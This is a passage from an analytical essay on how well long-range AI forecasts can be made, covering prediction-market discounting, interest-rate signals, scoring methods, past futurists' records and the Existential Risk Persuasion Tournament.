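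Long-dated prices are also less accurate because traders know less about distant events. Gebele and Matthes tried to separate this effect from the discount. They took Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, and used the most expensive of them to estimate the discount at each length of time to resolution. In these near-certain contracts, adjusting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for underpricing to grow with time to resolution. The study left out markets that later reversed sharply, which may make the long-dated favourites look safer than they were, because long-dated contracts have more time to reverse. The adjustment had little effect on overall accuracy. The average Brier score worsened from 0.032 in the last 30 days to 0.107 at more than 180 days, and correcting for the discount improved the second figure only to 0.106,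 so most of the loss of accuracy came from traders knowing less about distant events.

None of these studies covers a contract lasting anywhere near ten years. The longest market in Page and Clemen's data ran for 649 days, and Le's most distant category is "more than a month". The width of the bands in the table follows from arithmetic, but where a ten-year price would settle within its band is a guess.

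### Interest payments and early sales

Exchanges can shrink the problem by paying interest on money tied up in contracts. In October 2024, Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced 4.05% interest on cash and open positions. By early December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% to American users with an average balance of at least $250, and it can change the rate at any time. Polymarket was paying 4% in spring 2026, but only on selected markets. Its March list had 13 events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none about AI.

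Interest at 3.5% narrows the gap considerably in the ten-year example but does not close it. If the price stays flat until the end and the trader leaves the interest in her account, she will pay up to 49 cents for YES and 33 cents for NO. The range of YES prices at which she won't trade narrows from 37–75 cents to 49–67 cents. An event with a 2% probability can still trade near 20 cents.

Another drawback is that the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, not on what the trader paid for it (Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). Someone who spends $500 on contracts that then fall to half the price earns interest on $250, even if she eventually turns out to be right.

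Kalshi and Polymarket have not paid interest for long enough to test its effect on multi-year contracts, so Maresca simulated markets with language models as the traders. This let him fix the true probability and give the traders the same information whether the contract paid in four days or two years. The longer wait moved prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in an earlier theoretical model and 4.7 to 10.9 in Page and Clemen's data. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. The results suggest that the older estimates combined the effect of discounting with the effect of traders knowing less about distant events. But language models may trade less impulsively and calculate more carefully than people who bet for fun, and results for two-year contracts may not hold for ten-year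 ones.

Intrade paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, but the long-dated bias persisted. Page and Clemen's explanation is that skilled traders lose much more than bank interest when their money is tied up. A trader who makes 2% on each bet and can place five a year gives up about 10% by freezing her money for a year. Gebele and Matthes add that paying interest on only some markets could worsen mispricing in the others. A trader who can earn 4% at little risk by holding both YES and NO in a rewarded market may demand a higher return before trading in an unrewarded one. Gebele and Matthes did not clearly see this effect in the data, but if it occurs, contracts on AI would be among those harmed.

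Traders can also sell before a question resolves. A trader who thinks an event is 60% likely may buy at 50 cents if she expects the price to reach 60 cents within a year, because the 20% gain is more than the 5% she could earn elsewhere. This is probably why long-dated markets work as well as they do. But her profit depends on what other traders think next year, whether or not they are right, and a thinly traded AI contract may have no buyer when she wants to sell.

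### When winning the bet is worth little

For the AI questions people care about most, the value of a future dollar depends on how the question resolves, which this section has so far assumed it does not. A trader who bets on human extinction can never collect, so YES is worthless to her even if she thinks extinction is likely, while NO pays out in every world where she is alive to spend the money. The contract's price therefore does not measure how likely traders think extinction is.

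Great wealth causes a similar problem. Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that the rewarded answer to "will we get unimaginable wealth?" is "no", because the prize matters less if the answer is yes. Suppose a trader gives an AI-driven economic boom a 50% chance and expects an extra dollar to be worth a tenth as much to her if it comes. Ignoring the wait for the payout, she would buy YES only below about 9 cents. The same effect can also make a trader pay too much. If her neighbour agrees on the 50% but expects to lose his job in the boom, an extra dollar may be worth three times as much to him then, and he would pay up to 75 cents. At prices between those two, they would bet against each other despite holding the same belief.

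The exchange also has to survive long enough to pay. Intrade stopped trading in 2013, the year Page and Clemen's article appeared.

### Reading AI expectations from interest rates

Bond markets are much larger than prediction markets, and governments sell bonds that mature in thirty years. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates already contain a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. People have less reason to save today if they expect AI to make them far richer by 2040, or to kill them by then. If enough investors held either view, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise.

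A textbook formula gives the size of the effect:

r = ρ + γg + x

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, r is 3%. If people expected growth of 20% a year, r would be 21%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points. Real rates in early 2023 were far below these levels, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

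In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how US bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or to see extreme outcomes (extinction or vast abundance) as less likely. That would be a strange reaction to better AI from investors who took transformative AI seriously. But there were few major releases in those two years, and bond prices also responded to much other news in the same weeks.

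I think the interest-rate argument is stronger than its critics often acknowledge, because a bond trader can profit as soon as other investors change their minds.

A trader who bets on interest rates does not have to wait for AGI to profit, but inferring expectations about AI from those rates rests on weak assumptions. The formula linking rates to expected growth treats the population as one person whose consumption grows. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, while everyone else feared for their jobs, most people might save more, and rates could fall. Government borrowing, central banks and the demand for safe assets also move rates, easily by enough to hide the effect of a modest probability of transformative AI. A trader who expects extinction can enjoy her profit only if other investors come to share her view well before it happens.

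### Points instead of money

Metaculus users lock up no money, so discounting doesn't distort their median in the same way. A forecaster who values a reward in ten years at 61% of its size still earns the most by answering honestly, though the wait gives her less reason to work hard on the answer. Extinction questions remain a problem, because she will collect her points only if the answer is no. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser about its risk of bankruptcy and will pay her at the end of the quarter. Because a bankrupt firm won't pay her, she does best by reporting zero risk.

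Points also affect how forecasters divide their time. Sempere wrote in 2023 that the Metaculus scoring rule had encouraged people to forecast on many questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ten-minute forecast earns 5 points on average and ten hours of research raises that to 20. A forecaster could instead spend those ten hours making sixty quick forecasts and earn 300 points. Platforms revise their scoring rules, and the problem is smaller in tournaments with few questions. But most forecasters are unpaid or badly paid, so few can spend weeks on one question about AI in 2036. Sempere adds that good hobbyists often leave as their careers advance and their time becomes more valuable, and that competing for points discourages them from sharing what they know.

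### Scoring forecasters without waiting

If the real answer will come too late, organisers can score forecasters on something known sooner. One option is a metaprediction, a forecast of what other forecasters or a later panel will say. The simplest version rewards people for giving the same answer as someone else. Lehmann shows why this fails with a game in which two players label a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write just "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species, so the rule rewards her for leaving out what she knows.

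*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more careful version. The organisers randomly divide forecasters into groups, take each group's median forecast, and pay its members according to how close that median is to another group's. This makes it harder for individuals to collude, and the medians cancel out some individual error. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the answers might be accurate because, if every group expects the others to aim for the truth, its best guess at their answer is its best guess at the truth.

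Their main experiment had 1,284 online participants and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants earned money for matching real outcomes, and others for matching the forecasts of a team of superforecasters. Both groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method can work under favourable conditions. As Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting a separate team of proven forecasters rather than each other, so they may have treated that team as a stand-in for the truth. Ten-year AI questions don't meet this condition because no team has a proven record on them.

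The wider evidence is limited. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and could not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, mainly because participants rarely understand how their answers affect their pay. In one study of low-probability events, scoring people against a combined forecast worked as well as using the Brier score. In another, people predicted the box-office revenue of Australian films much less accurately when their pay depended on the median guess than when it depended on the real figure, though one set of films may have been harder to predict.

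People may predict the consensus even when they have good reason to reject it. Suppose a forecaster has evidence for putting some AI risk at 40%, but expects the other group, which lacks that evidence, to say 10%. She earns the most by pulling her own group towards 10%. If both groups make the same error, neither loses any pay.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated threats to humanity, shows how hard such scores are to interpret. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted one another's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who predicted them worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that the best predictors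 plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower numbers.

Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone close to the majority view will predict the majority well without understanding much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly worried about AI overestimated how worried others were in the long run, which is consistent with both explanations. Scoring forecasters on how well they predict their colleagues would favour the majority even if the majority were wrong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for these methods but acknowledge that the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

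Chained questions replace one long wait with several short ones. An organiser asks what a named group will say in a year's time about the chance of AGI by 2036, and repeats the question every year. A forecaster who trusts the group's judgment and expects it to say 50% next year should say 50% now. She gets a score within a year, and a market on the question would tie up money for one year instead of ten, which narrows the band of uncorrected prices from 39 cents to about 5. But each link checks one opinion against a later one, so a bias that the group keeps for nine years goes unpenalised for nine years. Sempere also warns that every link adds work for the organisers.

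Organisers can also appoint a resolution council, a panel that will judge the answer when no statistic settles it. A council could estimate in 2030, for example, what share of 2023's office work AI had taken over. Using a council makes vague but important questions usable, and the council can give a provisional verdict long before the final one. Forecasters then have to predict the council's verdict, so they need to know who will sit on it and how its members think about AI.

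## What happened to older long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to judge how good long-range forecasts are by checking old ones against what happened. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety work and is now called Coefficient Giving. He found that past forecasting exercises teach surprisingly little, mostly because of how people wrote the forecasts down.

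Many older long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. Forecasters in 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, might or might not count, since it could only play chess. Other forecasts are precise, but the data needed to check them are missing. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and the researchers who checked this had to guess because their sources gave figures for other years.

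Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done well if they gave each a 50% chance, but poorly if they were 90% sure. Words like "likely" are a bad substitute. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who chose that phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against, according to a footnote in the review Open Philanthropy published.

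A high hit rate may just reflect easy questions. Comparing it with the hit rate of a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would help check this, but few forecasting exercises make that comparison possible. The forecasters also often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most famous studies ever checked the results.

Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, someone described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The study counted this forecast as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.

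### What *Expert Political Judgment* found

Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists in world politics gave numerical probabilities on carefully worded questions, mostly one to five years ahead. The popular account of the book is harsher than its results. The Long Now Foundation, for example, wrote that he had found pundits no better than a "dart-throwing chimp".

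Tetlock and colleagues deny that the book showed this. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and to beat base rates when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. But the forecasters did beat random guessing, which is much easier to beat than either of those.

The experts' accuracy in the book declined only slightly over longer periods. By the book's scoring, their forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and about 13% over longer periods, usually three to five years. The typical gap between their probabilities and the real frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16. The book contained almost no results for ten years or more, because those questions had not yet resolved. People also cite the book as proof that nobody can see more than five years ahead, a reading Tetlock encouraged when he wrote in 2015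 that the experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out".

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

A small side project asked about longer periods. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put the same question to 34 people and also asked them about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

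People counted as experts if they said the subject was a large part of their professional work. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The "base rate" columns show what someone would have scored by giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so beating the base-rate score took some skill.

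| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Over all three periods, experts' error averaged 0.034 on nuclear proliferation, compared with 0.057 for the others. On borders the experts did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092, a difference well within chance). Error grew about 2.5 times as fast with each extra year on borders as on nuclear proliferation.

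In their 25-year forecasts, the proliferation experts were more alarmed than the other forecasters about some countries and less alarmed about others. On average, they gave North Korea a 72% chance of proliferating, while the others gave it 52%, and the gaps for India and Pakistan were about as large. But they gave Saudi Arabia 6%, against 14% from the others. Their worst false alarm was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance.

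Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, adopt political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Building a nuclear bomb takes known technology and a government that wants one badly enough to put up with sanctions, and a specialist can check those conditions country by country. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that sanctions were no match for nationalist passions in South Asia and North Korea, and that North Korea was five to ten years away from a bomb. North Korea tested one nine years later. Borders change for too many different reasons for a similar checklist to work well.

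Pooling forecasts helped most at the longest range. At 25 years, a simple average of everyone's forecasts slightly beat a more elaborate method that had done better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people's forecasts at that range differed mostly because of random error rather than because they knew different things.

### How a yearly risk adds up

The study also tested whether people understood cumulative risk, the chance that something happens at least once over a long period. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, the chance of getting through one year without it is 99%. The chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or 36.6%. So the chance of at least one war in the century is 63.4%. In general,

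P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

where f is the chance in each period and T the number of periods. People who simply add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who carry the yearly figure over unchanged get 1%.

The forecasters came closer to this formula than to simple addition. But those who gave an event 10% or more in the first five years usually raised the figure too little for the later periods. Someone who starts at 10% for five years should reach 41% for 25 years, if the risk stays the same.

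That condition rarely holds for AI, because the chance of reaching a milestone changes as the technology advances. The formula is still a useful check. Suppose a forecaster gives some AI disaster a 10% chance by 2031 and 12% by 2051. This implies that if the disaster hasn't happened by 2031, the risk over the next twenty years is only about 2%. She might believe that because she expects safety methods to mature quickly, but she may just have failed to adjust her first number enough for the longer period.

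### How far the study applies to AI

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The 1988 group included only four proliferation experts. Participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it makes the study nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters, where the difference between 0.1% and 4% matters a great deal.

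The number of questions also overstates the evidence. Only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests in 1998 followed India's. The experts' good record on nuclear war is even weaker evidence. They put the chance of one within ten years at 5%, against 13% from the others, and scored better because no war occurred. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on those questions against 0.73 for the others.

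For AI, the choice of subjects is an even bigger limitation. The researchers wanted to give forecasters a fair chance, so they chose subjects that change slowly. Fewer than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years. A forecaster who gave every country a 0% chance would have scored 0.12 on the 25-year proliferation questions, far better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The researchers attributed the forecasters' success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

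Assuming no change works very badly for forecasting a technology that advances as fast as AI. The proliferation experts could also study countries that had already built a bomb, but AI forecasters have no finished AGI to study. Questions about AI milestones therefore look more like the border questions, and are probably harder. The study may be a better guide to slower-moving questions around AI, such as which countries can make the most advanced chips.

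### The dispute over futurists

Another way to judge long-range forecasting is to score people who made many predictions about technology. In 2022 Karnofsky reached a fairly favorable verdict in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the answer. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their stories rather than their accuracy, which reduces the risk that they were chosen because their predictions came true.

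Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding those Arb marked "ambiguous or near miss", Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Arb concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" (Leech, 2022, *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*). In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens and only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

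The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion the same year. He graded the predictions of the futurists listed on Wikipedia strictly as written. Most of the futurists had been too vague, or had looked too far ahead, to receive a percentage. Of the rest, Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Michio Kaku 3%, and Ray Kurzweil 7%, though Kurzweil's admirers often credit him with 86%.

Some of the disagreement comes from how predictions were marked. Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves out near misses, which Luu would count as wrong. Counting Arb's whole middle category as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Those figures are still several times higher than Luu's, so the rest of the gap must come from which forecasters each side chose and what each accepted as a prediction. For example, Luu found that Arb had marked a passage "unambiguously right" when it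 only asked a series of questions about computers in sport.

A later check gives Arb's scores some support. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score predictions from one Asimov article. Ten of these matched predictions Arb had scored, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb did, though it was generally harsher. But Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, and one article is a very small test.

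How accurate Kurzweil's 1999 predictions look depends heavily on the scoring method. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong rated them, and Karnofsky reports that for 2009, ten years ahead, they found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu points out that if you average the ratings for each 2019 prediction, only 3 of the 105 come out as true. However, averaging moves predictions that raters disagreed about towards the middle, so only 32 come out as plainly false too, although 52% of the individual ratings were "false".

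Neither side has a good measure of how hard the predictions were. Arb rated difficulty from 1 to 5, but its scorers already knew how things had turned out. Clarke did better on the predictions rated difficult (58%) than on all his predictions (47%), which makes me doubt that the ratings reflect how hard each one looked at the time.

Older forecasts may also have been overconfident. Open Philanthropy (2017) discusses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, as a founding work of futurology. The book listed 100 technologies likely to arrive by 2000, and a later assessment found about 45% of the forecasts accurate. Muehlhauser thinks the book implied 90–95% confidence, which would make Kahn and Wiener badly overconfident. Karnofsky replies that they could still make interesting predictions that had a reasonable chance of coming true. Both can be right, and a planner can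 make good use of a forecast with a 45% chance of coming true if its likelihood isn't overstated.

Karnofsky and Luu disagree about whether today's AI forecasters have better methods. Karnofsky argues that they do, because they survey experts, practise calibration and spend thousands of hours on a single report, whereas the novelists mostly guessed. Luu replies that extra work adds little if the answer still depends on a guess. He cites a well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive, in which the probability of arrival by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. He thinks nobody with deep knowledge of computer chips chose that input.

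Luu's objection is a strong reason to distrust the model's exact figures. It is a weaker argument against Karnofsky's main claim, which is only that transformative AI this century is likely enough to take seriously. Even the 34% figure would support that claim, though Luu thinks it is too high without a better argument.

Luu did find some people with good records. About half of the programmer Steve Yegge's predictions were right, and Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the 1990s that correctly described much of how the internet would develop. These people knew their subjects in detail, while the futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything. However, Luu chose these successes from memory, and Yegge was mostly looking only five to ten years ahead.

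### Early predictions about AI

Early predictions about AI itself have a poor record. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 paper. Most often, the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years in the future, and experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', or from old ones that had already failed. Such a date is near enough to be exciting, but the prediction can't be checked for a long time. Someone who gave the usual answer in 2012 would have named a year between 2027 and 2037, which is when many forecasters now expect AGI. The usual answer may turn out to be right this time, but that wouldn't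 show that the people who gave it could forecast.

Kurzweil's record on AI is more mixed than his overall score suggests. In 1990 he correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, but Luu did not score that prediction. He expected a voice-operated typewriter by 1985, but Luu dates usable speech recognition to around 2013. He expected telephones that translate conversations in the early 2000s, but Luu still found them poor in 2022. In both cases he foresaw a real technology but was wrong about the date by well over a decade.

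These early forecasters mostly expected AI too soon, but many recent forecasts of its test scores have been too low. A planner therefore can't correct today's forecasts just by adding a few years.

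## Tournaments that paid people for accurate forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has few of the faults that make older forecasts hard to judge. Its 169 participants gave numerical answers to 172 questions with written resolution criteria and could earn money for accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

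About half the participants in the tournament (XPT) were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in a team of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined a team that mixed the two, and finally could revise their forecasts until the end of October. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions due to resolve by 2030. On later questions, they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for well-argued written reasons, because they wanted to see whether good arguments would change minds. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

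The experts were unrepresentative of their professions. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a threat to human survival. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Both comparisons appear in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, where one reader suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

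### The gap on AI

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Hadshar gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

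| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| a catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. For extinction by 2030, it was 200 times as high, so the superforecasters placed a much smaller share of the risk before 2030 than the experts did.

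The smallest of these numbers are unreliable. In the institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would be large compared with the gap between the groups.

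The gap made less difference to how people wanted money spent. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. This may be because they thought AI safety was short of money.

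Part of the disagreement was about timing. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could pass a long Turing test and several other trials was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Only some participants answered, so the starting figures differ from those in the table. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI arrived.

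The survey also shows that the answers were inconsistent. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Afterwards, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition based on AI replacing human labour. The different wording may explain that gap, but not their answers on growth. Their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one.

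### Why the debate changed so little

The organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' judgment would produce a consensus, but few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI did shrink by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%, though only nine of the experts answered that question.

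Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if people weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. However, that pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

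Some participants blamed the format. One had wanted video calls instead of comment threads. Another waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. He also found his teammates' notes hasty and hard to follow. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

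In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, accepts that both groups may be wrong. He defends publishing their estimates because policy debates already assume these risks are big enough to matter, usually without anyone stating how big.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the answers with the forecasts. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

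| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in July 2025. This was less than three years after the forecasts were made, but the superforecasters' median date had been 2035 and the experts' 2030. If the forecasts were scored on whether this would happen by 2025, the superforecasters would get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

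The experts gave each of these four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by only about three to one. If they were independent, they would be strong evidence for that view, because multiplying the probabilities makes all four together about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

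The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but the faster change came only in AI. This makes it harder to credit the AI experts' better results to their knowledge alone, since general optimism about their own field would have produced the same pattern.

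Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited both rules. The "no change" rule would have failed on the Olympiad question, but few questions were like that one.

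The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. That is roughly the difference between an average participant and one who beats five in six of the others. There is weak evidence that the median did better than assuming no change, and no evidence that it did better than extending the trend.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe about 2100?

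The institute had hoped to use the early results to judge the long-range forecasts. If the most accurate people had all given low risks, or all high ones, that would have been a reason to favor their estimates. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks were all close to zero.

This result weakens the common argument that superforecasters' lower numbers deserve more trust because their records are better. In this tournament, superforecasters did not have better records than the experts, and the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried than the others. The result equally weakens the claim that accurate forecasters are more worried.

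It can't show that forecasting skill has no connection with being right about 2100. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, so the study could test only whether accurate people tend to hold a particular view. Even for that, 38 questions measure skill poorly. If a share R of the differences in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R.

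If R is a quarter, which is a guess, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry about AI would appear as 0.15, which can arise by chance with 169 people. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3 and would probably have stood out. The data would therefore be evidence against a strong link but could easily miss a moderate one. R may be even lower because many of the answers depend on the same trends.

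The overall score also combines forecasts on different subjects. Someone who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen looks average, although only the first forecast is good evidence of her judgment about AI. Even a perfect record of forecasting AI test scores would not show which group was right, because the groups mostly disagreed about what powerful AI would do to people, and none of the four AI outcomes in the table is evidence about that.

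### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of the concerned group. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Pairs from opposite sides held video calls, mostly with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views.

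The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even that small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave as their reason that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. (The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't measure how far apart experts and superforecasters are in general.)

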